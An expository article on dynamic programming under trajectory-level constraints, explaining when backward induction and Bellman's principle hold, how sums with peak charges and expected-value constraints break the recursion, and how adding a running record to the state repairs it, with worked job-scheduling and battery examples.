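# Dynamic programming under constraints on whole trajectories

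## What backward induction needs from a problem

Dynamic programming is a method for choosing a series of decisions when each decision changes the situation in which the next is made. The mathematician Richard Bellman introduced it in the 1950s, when he used "programming" to mean planning. Typical uses include inventory management, equipment replacement and flying aircraft economically, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Dynamic programming*. When the number of decisions is fixed, the method works by backward induction. One solves the last decision first, for every situation in which it could arise, then uses those answers to solve the decision before it, and so on back to the first.

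Backward induction always returns a plan and a value for that plan. If the problem lacks the structure the method requires, either may be wrong, and the arithmetic will not show that the structure is missing.

### States, policies and the recursion

A sequential decision problem runs over steps $t = 1, \dots, T$, where $T$ is the *horizon*. At each step the decision-maker observes a *state* $x$, which describes the current situation, and picks an available *action* $a$. The action earns a reward $r_t(x,a)$ and moves the system to a new state $x'$. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, from what the decision-maker has observed so far. In a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the probabilities of the next state, whether known or unknown, depend only on the current state and action. A deterministic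 problem is the special case in which each action leads to one certain next state, so a policy is equivalent to a plan, a list of actions that one could write in advance.

The *value function* $V_t(x)$ is the largest expected total reward that any policy can collect from step $t$ to the end, starting in state $x$. Backward induction computes it with the Bellman equation:

$$V_t(x) = \max_a \{\, r_t(x,a) + \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(x')] \,\}, \qquad V_{T+1}(x) = 0.$$

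The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. An action's score is its immediate reward plus the average value of the next state, and the highest score is the value of the current state. Since $V_{T+1}$ is zero everywhere, the equation gives $V_T$ directly, then $V_{T-1}$ from $V_T$, and so on. Recording the maximising action for each state at each step also gives an optimal policy for every starting state, since the calculation does not depend on where the process starts.

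### Three jobs

Three jobs arrive in turn, and a worker accepts or declines each as it comes. A declined job does not return.

| Job | Worth | Hours it takes | Best total from this job onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 3 | 16 |
| Second | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Third | 4 | 2 | 4 |

With no limit on hours, the state is just the job now on offer. At the third job, accepting earns 4 and declining earns 0, so the value is 4. At the second, either choice leads to the third job, which is worth 4. Accepting therefore yields 5 + 4 = 9 and declining yields 0 + 4 = 4, so the value is 9. At the first, accepting yields 7 + 9 = 16 and declining yields 0 + 9 = 9, so the value is 16. The worker accepts all three jobs and works seven hours.

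That is clear without an algorithm, but the recursion saves work on longer lists. Thirty such jobs allow $2^{30}$ plans, a little over a billion, while the recursion scores two actions at each of thirty steps, or sixty sums in all. It needs so few because it keeps only the best continuation from each state and discards the others. The method is sound only if no discarded continuation is needed for the best overall plan.

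### Cutting and pasting

Bellman's *principle of optimality* holds that the tail of an optimal plan, the part from some step onward, is itself optimal for the shorter problem that begins there. Jones and Peet (2018), in *Extensions of the Dynamic Programming Framework*, prove this by contradiction for objectives that are sums. In a deterministic problem, an optimal plan that passes through state $y$ at step $s$ has total reward $A + B$, where $A$ is the reward before step $s$ and $B$ is the reward from step $s$ onward. If the tail were not optimal from $y$, some other permitted tail would have reward $B' > B$. Following the original plan up to step $s$ and then switching to that tail would give $A + B' > A + B$, so the original plan would not be optimal, which is a contradiction.

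The argument rests on three assumptions:

1. **The state determines the future.** Someone found the rival tail by looking at a problem that starts in $y$. It has to pass through the same states and earn the same rewards when a particular head comes before it.
2. **The total is increasing in the value of the tail.** This is the step from $B' > B$ to $A + B' > A + B$.
3. **The permitted tails depend only on the current state.** The rival tail was allowed as a plan starting from $y$. The pasted plan, old head and new tail together, has to be allowed too.

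The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry calls the requirement on the state the absence of "after-effects", meaning that earlier actions may influence the future only through the state they produced. Whether a problem meets this requirement depends partly on how the state is defined. Brede and Botta (2020), in *On the Correctness of Monadic Backward Induction*, describe a machine that must perform four operations, where the set-up cost of each can depend on the operation before it. The number of completed operations would not be enough as the state, because two machines that had each completed two operations could face different set-up costs. Brede and Botta instead use the sequence of operations already performed, which determines those costs.

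The assumption about permitted tails is easy to miss because it holds automatically in ordinary problems. Jones and Peet do note that in their class of problems "feasibility is inherited". Their limits apply to each state and each action separately, in the form "at time $t$ the state must lie in this set", so a head and a tail that each respect the limits always join into a plan that does too.

The recursion follows from the same reasoning. If the decision-maker first takes action $a$ and moves from $x$ to $x'$, the rest of the plan is worth at most $V_{t+1}(x')$, so the whole plan is worth at most $r_t(x,a) + V_{t+1}(x')$. Following the best plan from $x'$ reaches that bound, so maximizing the bound over $a$ gives $V_t(x)$.

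In a random problem, one can change how a policy continues from a single state and leave the other branches alone. Suppose that a policy reaches $y$ at step $s$ with probability $p$, and that a better continuation from $y$ would add $\delta$ on average. Switching to it raises the expected total by $p\delta$. An optimal policy therefore continues optimally from every state that it reaches with positive probability, but it can do anything in states that it never reaches. That is why Jones and Peet define the principle for random problems with the qualification "with probability one". The recursion produces a policy that also acts optimally in the unreached states, although an optimal policy doesn't have to.

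### Addition is sufficient but not necessary

Dynamic programming works for additive objectives, which are sums of terms that each depend on a single step, but it also works for many others. The pasting argument relies on only one property of addition, that a better tail makes a better whole, and many other operations share that property. Encyclopedia of Mathematics therefore goes too far in stating that dynamic programming is "applicable to additive objective functions only" and that relaxing this restriction complicates the method unduly.

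In the 1960s, operations researchers worked out what backward induction needs from a problem. Mitten (1964), in *Composition Principles for Synthesis of Optimal Multistage Processes*, gave conditions on the function that combines returns under which one can build an optimal process out of optimal subprocesses. Denardo (1966), in *Elements of sequential decision processes*, stated the condition plainly as the requirement that increasing the return from future states cannot decrease the present return. He showed that where it holds, some policy is optimal for all states simultaneously. The fully worked version used here comes from Furukawa and Iwamoto (1976), in *Dynamic Programming on Recursive Reward Systems*. They observed that Bellman had never put his justification in precise mathematical form, which left the range of objectives it covered unexplained.

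Their condition has two parts. Write $G_t$ for the total from step $t$ onward. The objective is *recursive* if one can compute $G_t$ from the current step and the total of the tail, with no other information about the tail:

$$G_t = \varphi_t(x_t, a_t, G_{t+1}).$$

It is *monotone* if $\varphi_t$ never falls when its last argument rises, and *strictly monotone* if $\varphi_t$ always rises with it. Ordinary addition is the case $\varphi_t(x,a,g) = r_t(x,a) + g$. For a deterministic problem with a recursive and monotone objective, the recursion becomes

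$$V_t(x) = \max_a \varphi_t(x, a, V_{t+1}(x')).$$

The proof is the one just given for sums, with $\varphi_t$ in place of the plus sign. In some problems with infinitely many actions, plans can get arbitrarily close to the best value, but none attains it. For these problems, Furukawa and Iwamoto also require that a small gain $\varepsilon$ in the tail raise the total by at most a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon$. This requirement is unnecessary if some plan attains the best value, as always happens with finitely many actions and a finite horizon.

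A product of rewards passes the test as long as no factor is negative. If the product already contains a factor of −1, the decision-maker wants the smallest possible tail, but a recursion that keeps only the largest has discarded it. *A Generalization of Bellman's Equation with Application to Path Planning* (Jones and Peet, 2020) minimises costs, where Furukawa and Iwamoto maximise rewards, and adds further cases, including the time a vehicle takes to reach a target and a running cost that may stop at a random moment.

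Looking for such a structure before trying a more demanding method can save computation time. In one experiment, Jones and Peet minimised a deeply nested chain of square roots in two ways. The generalised recursion took time that grew in proportion to the horizon. The other method made the objective additive by carrying past states and actions along in the state, and it took time that grew like $2^T$.

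### The maximum in a deterministic problem

Suppose that only the best single reward along the way counts, as it might for a chemist who runs a series of experiments and will develop just one of the compounds. The recursion is

$$V_t(x) = \max_a \max\{\, r_t(x,a),\; V_{t+1}(x') \,\}.$$

If the worker with three jobs cares only about the most valuable job done, the values from last to first are 4, 5 and 7.

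Furukawa and Iwamoto work a less trivial case, with three states, three actions and a hundred steps. The largest reward that any available move earns is 18, and the only move that earns it leads from state 2 to state 3. From state 1 one can step into state 2, but from state 3 every action leads to state 1. Starting at the end with a terminal reward of zero, the recursion gives these values:

| Steps left | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
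|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 18 | 10 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| 3 or more | 18 | 18 | 18 |

At each step backward through the table, the 18 spreads to every state that has a move to a state with the value 18. The calculation uses no addition, and the answers are exact.

The maximum is monotone but not strictly monotone, so an optimal plan can have a suboptimal tail. For the worker who counts only the best job, accepting the first job and declining the other two gives 7, which is optimal, yet the tail of that plan earns 0 when it could have earned 5. Improving the tail would not change the total, so the pasting argument produces no contradiction. Furukawa and Iwamoto therefore distinguish two principles. Under plain monotonicity, they prove the weak principle that replacing the tail of an optimal plan with the best tail leaves the total unchanged. They derive Bellman's full principle, that every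 tail of an optimal plan is itself optimal, from strict monotonicity. The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants a solution, because the plan that the recursion constructs is optimal either way. It matters to someone checking another person's plan, because with a merely monotone objective a suboptimal tail does not prove that the whole plan is suboptimal.

Jones and Peet show that the full principle also holds when the optimal plan is unique. So if a problem has exactly one optimal plan and the tail of that plan is not optimal, no choice of $\varphi_t$ can put the objective into monotone recursive form. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the converse also holds, so that the principle would identify exactly the monotone recursive objectives.

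Jones and Peet had already used an example of this kind in their work on household batteries, where the electricity bill has one part that adds up over time and another that depends on the highest rate of use. Each part passes the test alone, but their sum fails it. In the example, a quantity starts at 0 and must stay between 0 and $h$, and on each of three steps one can raise it by $h$, lower it by $h$ or leave it unchanged. The cost is a sum of small charges and credits plus the highest level reached. The unique optimal plan is up, down, up, with a cost of $-\tfrac{3}{2}h$. When the last step is considered alone, starting from level 0, going up earns a credit of $h/2$ but sets a peak of $h$, for a net cost of $h/2$, so staying put at a cost of 0 looks better. In the full plan, the first step has already set the peak at $h$, so the last rise earns the credit without raising the peak. The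 best last step therefore depends on whether the level was high before, which cannot be determined from the current level.

### The maximum under chance

In a random problem the maximum fails even without a sum beside it. Let $X$ be a reward that is 0 or 2 with equal odds, and suppose that the decision-maker has already secured a reward of 1. The better of the two is 1 if $X$ comes out 0 and 2 if it comes out 2, so

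$$\mathbb{E}\max(1, X) = 1.5.$$

A recursion that stores only the expected value of the tail knows that $X$ is worth 1 on average, and computes

$$\max(1, \mathbb{E}X) = 1.$$

Addition has no such trouble: $\mathbb{E}(1 + X)$ and $1 + \mathbb{E}X$ are both 2.

The error can change the decision as well as the computed value. Suppose that the last step offers a choice between $X$ and a certain 1.2. Someone with nothing in hand should take the 1.2, since $X$ averages only 1. But someone who already holds 1 should gamble, because that gives 1.5 on average and the safe option gives only 1.2. The best continuation therefore depends on the past, even though the dynamics are as simple as possible and every continuation is permitted. This happens because, under chance, the total is no longer an increasing function of one number that summarises the tail.

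Furukawa and Iwamoto call the missing property *stochastic recursiveness*. Roughly, averaging over the future and then combining with the current step must give the same result as combining first and averaging afterwards. Sums and products with nonnegative factors have this property. The maximum and the minimum do not in general, so Furukawa and Iwamoto confine them to deterministic problems.

Quah and Quek published the faulty recursion in 2006, according to *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They proposed a method for learning to maximise the expected highest reward, with later rewards discounted. But they wrongly exchanged the expectation and the maximum, so their method in effect maximised the highest of the expected rewards. Later researchers repaired the method by adding variables to the state.

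The exchange can only understate the true value for a maximum, but it can overstate it for a minimum, which is worse when the concern is the worst step of a trajectory. With the same $X$, the average of $\min(1, X)$ is 0.5, while $\min(1, \mathbb{E}X)$ is 1, so the exchange gives twice the true value.

Brede and Botta consider a more general class of problems, in which uncertainty need not be probabilistic and outcomes need not be summarised by an average. In one of their examples, a climate policy has to do as well as possible in the worst case. They distinguish the quantity that the recursion computes from the quantity that the decision-maker set out to maximise. These can differ, though textbooks tend not to separate them. Brede and Botta give three conditions under which the two agree, with a computer-checked proof. The conditions hold for the standard deterministic and stochastic problems,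 and the paper also gives examples where they fail.

An infinite horizon has no last step to start from, so proofs need something more. They often use a contraction property, meaning that each pass of the recursion shrinks the gap between any two candidate value functions. Discounting gives the recursion this property. Bertsekas, in *Abstract Dynamic Programming*, discusses both Denardo's 1967 contraction models and his own 1977 models, which rely on monotonicity alone. Monotonicity holds far more often than contraction. QuantEcon's online text on dynamic programming describes the theory's operators as "almost universally order preserving", or monotone, including those that are not contractions.

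### What a limit on the whole trajectory changes

A *trajectory-level constraint* is one that any completed trajectory either meets or breaks, such as a cap on the total fuel that a vehicle burns. The cap breaks the third assumption, that the permitted tails depend only on the current state. The state still determines what happens next, because the cap does not change how the vehicle moves, and the objective is still a sum in which a better tail makes a better total. But two drivers can be at the same junction, one with ten litres of the allowance left and the other with two, and a route that is open to the first would put the second over the cap. If the state records only the junction, the recursion stores a single best tail for both drivers, which is wrong for at least one of them whenever their best permitted routes differ.

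The same problem arises in the three-job example once the worker has only four hours, because accepting the first job uses three of them. A cap on a policy's *average* cost also interferes with pasting in, though less obviously, because whether the cap allows a high-cost tail in one state depends on the policy's costs on branches that the current trajectory never visits.

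## Testing whether a constraint breaks the recursion

Two questions settle whether backward induction can handle a constraint without any change to the state.

1. Can one completed trajectory meet or break the constraint, or does the constraint apply only to a policy's probabilities over trajectories?
2. Suppose that two histories reach the same state at the same time, and that each still has at least one lawful completion. Do both always permit the same continuations?

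A constraint is *stage-separable* if one can enforce it exactly by fixing which actions are allowed at each time and state. This is possible when each trajectory meets or breaks the constraint on its own and histories that share a state always permit the same continuations. The recursion then runs as usual but maximises over only the allowed actions. Any other constraint requires a repair, which depends on which of these two conditions fails.

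### Single trajectories and whole distributions

The four-hour limit on the worker with three jobs is a trajectory-level constraint, because anyone can check it by adding up the hours on a finished timesheet. Suppose instead that the worker must average at most four hours over many lists of jobs. A single five-hour timesheet doesn't show whether the worker meets this limit, because the average depends on how often the worker's policy leads to five hours and how many hours it leads to otherwise. The limit on the average is a *distribution-level constraint*, a constraint on the probabilities of trajectories under a policy.

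Adding more history to the state does not restore the recursion under a distribution-level constraint. Suppose that a fair coin sends a driver down the north road or the south road. Each road has a shortcut with a toll of 1, and the driver's average toll must not exceed 0.5. The driver can meet this cap by using only the north shortcut or only the south shortcut, but a driver who uses both pays 1 on every trip. Whether the driver may take the north shortcut therefore depends on what the driver would have done on the south road. Only one history leads to each road, so the question about histories would not reveal this problem, and one has to ask about the level of the constraint first.

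Safety constraints come in both kinds, often under similar names. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven common forms from reinforcement learning, the field that studies how systems learn a policy from experience. Four of the seven are distribution-level:

- a cap on the expected total cost
- a cap on the expected number of visits to unsafe states
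- a cap on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state
- a cap on the expected cost at each step

The other three are *almost-sure constraints*, trajectory-level constraints that must hold with probability one. One limits the total cost, another limits the cost of each step to a fixed threshold, and the third limits the cost of each step to a threshold that varies over time. Only the limits on single steps are stage-separable, and the three jobs below illustrate why the limit on the total is not.

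Two of the names are easy to misread. Wachi and colleagues' "state constraint" caps the expected number of visits to unsafe states, with later visits discounted. A policy may therefore enter those states if it does so rarely enough, and the constraint bans them outright only when the cap is zero. Their "expected instantaneous" constraint applies at every time step, but it can't always be checked locally. The driver's toll cap has exactly this form, and it ties the two roads together.

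*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a cap on expected cost becomes stricter if the expectation is removed and the cap must hold almost surely. A policy whose trajectories cost 0 or 8 with equal probability meets a cap of 4 on expected cost, but it violates an almost-sure cap of 4 because half of its trajectories cost 8.

Swapping one distribution-level constraint for another can change the problem too. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe visits, so a cap on the undiscounted expected number guarantees the same cap on the probability. Wachi and colleagues report that Ono and co-workers used this inequality in 2015 to approximate a limit on failure probability conservatively. However, a cap on the probability does not guarantee the same cap on the expected number. If a policy enters the unsafe region in 5%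 of runs and spends ten steps there each time, its failure probability is 0.05 but its expected count is 0.5. A 10% limit on failure probability accepts this policy, while a cap of 0.1 on the expected count rejects it. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that a suitable choice of cost can make an expected-cost cap imply a probabilistic one, but that the two are not equivalent.

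The distinction disappears if neither the problem nor the policy involves chance, because the policy produces a single trajectory and the average cost is the cost of that trajectory.

### The continuation test

The question about histories tests the third assumption behind pasting, that the permitted tails depend only on the current state. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the tail problem runs from step $t$ to the end under the same dynamics and control constraints as the original problem. A limit on single actions carries over to the tail unchanged, but when the limit is on a total, the tail's limit depends on how much the earlier steps used.

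The test compares only histories that still have a lawful completion, because otherwise it would reject some constraints that don't break the recursion. Suppose a robot must never enter a pit. It could reach the same spot by going through the pit, which leaves no lawful completion, or around it, which may leave many. This difference is harmless because a recursion that forbids entering the pit never has to plan from a history that includes it.

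A constraint that passes the test is stage-separable. In a deterministic problem, we can allow, at each time and state, exactly the actions that some lawful trajectory takes there. Suppose a plan uses only allowed actions and its history so far has a lawful completion. Some lawful trajectory takes the plan's next action in the same state at the same time. Because the constraint passes the test, the rest of that trajectory is also lawful after the plan's own history. The plan therefore still has a lawful completion after the action, and the same holds at every later step. At the end, the history is the whole trajectory, which is therefore lawful. The list of allowed actions also excludes no lawful trajectory, since it includes every action that any lawful trajectory takes.

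In a random problem, a history has a lawful completion if some policy for the remaining steps satisfies the rule under every possible random outcome. The continuations to compare are policies instead of fixed plans, but the argument is otherwise the same. In both settings, the list can exclude an action that breaks no rule itself but leads to a dead end. Rules that must hold at every step therefore require a search for the *viable states*, those from which some policy can keep the rule satisfied for all remaining steps.

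A constraint that fails the test has no such list. Suppose a continuation $c$ is lawful after history $h$ but not after history $h'$, although $h'$ has some other lawful completion. A list that permits every lawful trajectory must include the actions in $h$, $c$ and $h'$, so it also permits the unlawful trajectory $h'$ followed by $c$. Shortening the list enough to exclude every unlawful trajectory also excludes at least one lawful trajectory. If each step of that lawful trajectory earns a reward of 1 and every other step earns 0, the shortened list excludes the best plan.

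Two histories and one continuation are enough to show that a constraint breaks the recursion. To show that it doesn't, one writes the constraint as a list of allowed actions for each time and state. This list may be hard to compile even when it exists. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes explicit constraints, which can be checked with a formula, from implicit ones, which a system must learn a function to check for each state and action. An implicit constraint can still be stage-separable.

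The result of the test also depends on what the state includes. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use has to stay within its available battery until it reaches a charging station. If the state is only the car's position, the constraint fails the test, just as the cap on fuel did. It passes if the state also includes the battery's charge, because the constraint then only requires that the charge not fall below zero. Adding the charge is one case of adding a running record to the state.

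A constraint that fails the test may still leave the answer unchanged, so it is worth solving the problem without the constraint first. If the solution satisfies the constraint anyway, it is also optimal with the constraint, because adding a constraint can only remove alternatives. For example, the three jobs take seven hours together, so the unconstrained solution already fits the schedule of a worker with seven hours available.

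### Three jobs in four hours

Under a four-hour limit, the worker can reach the second job with either of two histories. Both can be completed without exceeding the limit, since the worker can always decline the remaining jobs.

| First job | Hours left | Lawful continuations | Best tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | 4 | Accept both remaining jobs, either one or neither | Accept both, worth 9 |
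| Accepted | 1 | Decline both remaining jobs | Decline both, worth 0 |

The constraint fails the test because both rows have the same state, the job now on offer, but different allowed continuations.

A recursion that ignores this does the same calculation as when hours are unlimited. For both choices at the first job, it adds 9, the value of accepting both later jobs, so it selects the plan that takes seven hours.

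Following the recursion's plan but accepting only jobs that still fit keeps the worker within the hours limit, but it can miss the best plan. Here the worker accepts the first job, has one hour left and must decline the other two, for a total of 7. The best plan within the limit declines the first job and accepts the other two, which earns 9 in exactly four hours. Checking the hours doesn't correct the comparison at the first job, where the recursion counted earnings from the other two jobs in the value of accepting, even though accepting rules them out.

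The loss can be far larger than 2. If the first job were worth 1 and the other two 100 each, the recursion would compare 201 with 200 and accept the first job. The worker would finish with 1 instead of 200.

A fixed list of allowed actions does not solve the problem either. The worker has five lawful plans: do nothing, do any one job, or do the second and third. A list that allows all three jobs permits seven hours of work. Forbidding the first job keeps the worker within the limit and happens to leave the best plan available, but it rules out doing the first job alone. If that job were worth 10 instead of 7, doing it alone would be the best plan.

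### A sum plus a peak charge

Comparing histories can also show that the objective breaks the recursion. It does if two histories reach the same state and permit the same continuations but differ in which continuation is best. Jones and Peet's battery example, outlined in the previous section, illustrates this.

The peak term represents a *demand charge*, which some utilities add to the bill because they have to build enough capacity to meet peak demand. Jones and Peet (2017), in *Solving Dynamic Programming with Supremum Terms in the Objective*, noted that both major utilities in Arizona had mandatory demand charges for residential customers. A home battery can lower the charge by shifting use away from the peak.

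Write $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_2$ for the three moves, each of which is $h$, $-h$ or 0, and $x_k$ for the level after $k$ moves. The cost to minimise is

$$-u_0 + u_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}u_2 + \max_k x_k.$$

A rise on the first move therefore earns $h$, a fall on the second earns $h$, and a rise on the third earns $h/2$. Eight of the 27 possible sequences of moves keep the level between 0 and $h$, as the example requires.

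| Moves | Levels | Sum of charges | Peak | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0, 0)$ | $0, 0, 0, 0$ | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| $(0, 0, h)$ | $0, 0, 0, h$ | $-h/2$ | $h$ | $h/2$ |
| $(0, h, 0)$ | $0, 0, h, h$ | $h$ | $h$ | $2h$ |
| $(0, h, -h)$ | $0, 0, h, 0$ | $3h/2$ | $h$ | $5h/2$ |
| $(h, 0, -h)$ | $0, h, h, 0$ | $-h/2$ | $h$ | $h/2$ |
| $(h, 0, 0)$ | $0, h, h, h$ | $-h$ | $h$ | $0$ |
| $(h, -h, 0)$ | $0, h, 0, 0$ | $-2h$ | $h$ | $-h$ |
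| $(h, -h, h)$ | $0, h, 0, h$ | $-5h/2$ | $h$ | $-3h/2$ |

The optimum is $(h, -h, h)$. As the previous section showed, if we restart the problem after two moves and ignore the earlier peak, the last rise looks worse than staying at 0.

Staying is also optimal in the restarted problem when the level is $h$, because staying costs $h$ and falling costs $3h/2$. Choosing the last move this way therefore leaves only the four plans that end in 0. The best of them is $(h, -h, 0)$, which costs $-h$, or $h/2$ more than the optimal plan.

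A cap on the total cost fails the continuation test for the same reason. Suppose the cap is 0. The opening moves $(0, 0)$ and $(h, -h)$ both bring the level to 0 with one move left, and staying put is allowed after either. A rise is also allowed after $(h, -h)$, because it brings the total cost to $-3h/2$, but after $(0, 0)$ it would bring the total cost to $h/2$ and break the cap. If the cap of 0 applied only to the sum of charges, both last moves would be allowed after either opening, so the peak charge causes the failure here.

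The available last moves are 0 and $h$, as Jones and Peet write in the 2018 paper. The 2017 version misprints them as $-h$ and 0.

*A Generalization of Bellman's Equation* uses the same example to prove that a sum plus a maximum has no monotone recursion in general. Checking the possible combining functions one by one is impossible because there are uncountably many.

### Wording that misleads

A constraint on a whole run can be equivalent to a constraint on each step. Requiring the highest temperature in a run to stay below 80 degrees is the same as requiring every reading to stay below 80, so the constraint is stage-separable. A speed limit that changes during a journey, which Wachi and colleagues give as an example of a time-varying threshold, is also stage-separable because the allowed actions can differ from one time to the next.

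Requiring the temperature to reach 80 at some point fails the test, because two runs can both be at 70 when only one has already reached 80. That run can stay at 70 until the end, but the other still has to climb. Similarly, a rule that a van must visit the depot at some point fails, while a rule that it must finish there passes.

A cap on the range, the maximum minus the minimum, also fails. Suppose the cap is ten degrees and two runs are now at 68, one having been there throughout and the other having started at 60. Both can finish within the cap by staying at 68, but a next reading of 75 would give the first run a range of 7 and the second a range of 15. The cap fails because the limits it sets on the next reading depend on earlier readings, whereas fixed upper and lower limits would be stage-separable.

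A limit on change breaks the recursion unless the state includes the earlier value. If the state includes the current temperature, one can limit how far it moves in a single step by forbidding the actions that move it too far. A limit on how far the control setting moves between steps breaks the recursion if the state leaves out the previous setting. A cap on the hours worked in any three consecutive days also breaks it unless the state includes the hours worked on each of the previous two days.

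Rules about events usually depend on more than the current position. If a courier may visit each site only once and is now at site C, whether site B is still open depends on whether the courier has already been there. A rule that the courier must collect a key before opening a door has the same problem, because whether the courier has the key cannot be determined from the courier's position. Wachi and colleagues mention that some researchers write safety constraints in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, though they leave such constraints out of their own framework.

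A constraint on an average or a variance can be trajectory-level or distribution-level. A cap on a driver's average speed over one trip is trajectory-level, because the finished trip shows whether the driver stayed under it. A cap on average fuel use across all the trips a policy might produce is distribution-level. Jones and Peet consider the variance of a quantity over the steps of one trajectory, which can be computed from the finished trajectory. A cap on the variance of a policy's *return*, the total reward from a whole trajectory, is distribution-level because it limits how much returns vary across trajectories. Wachi and colleagues describe this cap as particularly useful in finance.

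A rule can refer to the future and still be stage-separable. Wachi and colleagues describe an algorithm by Moldovan and Abbeel that requires a system to guarantee it can return to its initial safe state. If the dynamics are known and the guarantee must be certain, whether the system can return depends only on its current state and the time left, so the rule is equivalent to banning certain states at certain times.

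### Common constraints and their repairs

The table below assumes that the state describes only the current physical situation, with no totals, counters or flags. It names three repairs:

- A *running record* is a quantity that one adds to the state and updates at each step, so that it holds everything about the past that bears on the constraint.
- A *multiplier* is a price per unit of constrained cost, which one subtracts from the reward so that one can drop the constraint.
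- A *promised allowance* is an amount of expected cost that one assigns to each possible next state and carries as part of the state.

| Constraint | Verdict | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the state or action at each step | Stage-separable | None |
| Cap on the maximum over a run | Stage-separable | None |
| Cap on the range over a run | Trajectory-level, breaks the recursion | Running record |
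| Cap on total cost in every run | Trajectory-level, breaks the recursion | Running record |
| Cap on cost in any window of several steps | Trajectory-level, breaks the recursion | Running record |
| Visit each site only once | Trajectory-level, breaks the recursion | Running record |
| One event before another | Trajectory-level, breaks the recursion | Running record |
| Cap on a bill that includes a peak charge | Trajectory-level, breaks the recursion | Running record |
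| Cap on variance over the steps of one run | Trajectory-level, breaks the recursion | Running record |
| Cap on expected total cost | Distribution-level, breaks the recursion | Multiplier or promised allowance |
| Cap on expected cost at each step | Distribution-level, breaks the recursion | Multiplier or promised allowance |
| Cap on the probability of ever failing | Distribution-level, breaks the recursion | Running record with a multiplier or promised allowance |
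| Cap on the variance of the return across runs | Distribution-level, breaks the recursion | Running record with multipliers |

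## Adding a running record to the state

If the state includes the hours already spent as well as the job on offer, a worker who has spent three hours and one who has spent none have separate entries in the recursion's table. The same fix works for every trajectory-level constraint, though for some the state becomes too large to use.

### The construction

The repair takes five steps.

1. Choose a running record $z$ whose final value, together with the final state, shows whether the trajectory was lawful. For a cap on total cost, this is the cost so far.
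2. Write down its starting value and its update, $z_{t+1} = \psi_t(x_t, a_t, z_t)$. The update may use the latest state, action and cost, but nothing older except the previous value of the record.
3. Replace the state $x$ with the pair $(x, z)$, called the *augmented state*.
4. Restate the constraint in terms of the pair, either as a condition on the last pair or as a list of allowed actions for each pair.
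5. Run the ordinary recursion over the pairs.

With the constraint at the last step, the recursion is

$$V_t(x,z) = \max_a \{\, r_t(x,a) + \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(x',z')] \,\}, \qquad z' = \psi_t(x,a,z),$$

where $V_{T+1}(x,z)$ is 0 if the final pair is lawful and $-\infty$ if it is not. An action that risks an unlawful end scores $-\infty$, however small the risk, so the recursion avoids it wherever a lawful alternative exists. If the starting pair itself has the value $-\infty$, no policy meets the constraint. A large finite penalty is not a safe substitute for $-\infty$. A penalty of 1,000 that applies with probability 0.001 lowers the score by only 1, and a modest reward can outweigh that.

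The pairs satisfy all three assumptions behind the pasting argument. The distribution of the next pair depends only on the current pair and the action. The total reward is still the sum of the rewards at each step, and the permitted tails now depend only on the current pair.

If no step can lower the running total, a total that exceeds the cap stays above it, so one can enforce the cap by forbidding any action that would push the total over it. But if later steps can lower the total and the cap applies only at the end, a trajectory may exceed the cap for a while and still satisfy the constraint, so the check has to wait until the last step.

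### Three jobs with hours spent as the record

The worker has four hours. The record starts at 0, and accepting a job adds the hours it takes. Since the total never decreases, the constraint can be written as a limit on the allowed actions: the worker may accept a job only if the new total is at most 4. The table lists every pair that can occur, in the order the recursion solves them.

| Job on offer | Hours spent | Accept | Decline | Value |
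|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 0 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Third | 2 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Third | 3 | Not allowed | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 9 |
| Second | 3 | Not allowed | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| First | 0 | 7 + 0 = 7 | 0 + 9 = 9 | 9 |

In symbols, $V_2(0) = 9$, $V_2(3) = 0$ and $V_1(0) = 9$. The recursion without a record added 9 to both sides of the comparison at the first job. With the record, accepting leads to $V_2(3)$ and declining leads to $V_2(0)$, so the comparison is 7 against 9 and the worker declines. The worker then accepts the second job with no hours spent and the third with two hours spent. If the first job were worth 10, the comparison would be 10 against 9, and the worker would do only that job.

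The table stays small for longer lists of jobs. If every job takes a whole number of hours and the limit is forty, the record has at most 41 allowed values. Thirty jobs then need at most 1,230 pairs and 2,460 sums, although there are more than a billion possible plans.

The hours left would work equally well as the record. The limit is then only the starting value of the record, so one table solves the problem for every limit:

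| Hours available | Best total |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 |
| 5 or 6 | 12 |
| 7 or more | 16 |

### Objectives and constraints that one can compute forwards

Jones and Peet developed the construction for objectives such as the electricity bill with a peak charge. It covers constraints as well, because a constraint is a function of the trajectory with two values, lawful and unlawful. They call a function of the trajectory *forward separable* if one can compute it in a single pass from the first step to the last while carrying a list of numbers:

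$$z_2 = \psi_1(x_1,a_1), \qquad z_{t+1} = \psi_t(x_t,a_t,z_t), \qquad J = \psi_{T+1}(x_{T+1}, z_{T+1}).$$

The *representation dimension* is the largest number of entries the list ever has. If the original state has $n$ numbers and the representation dimension is $l$, the augmented state has $n + l$ numbers.

The recursive objectives of Furukawa and Iwamoto work in the opposite direction, combining each step with the total of everything after it. A forward separable objective doesn't need that structure. In the augmented problem, the objective is a sum in which every term is zero except the last, which is $J$. The ordinary proof for sums therefore applies, including in stochastic problems.

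In the earlier example, only the best reward counts, and the last step is a choice between a certain 1.2 and a gamble on 0 or 2. If the state records the best reward so far, the last step has separate entries for a record of 0 and a record of 1. The recursion combines the recorded reward with the final one before averaging, so it finds the right choice in each case.

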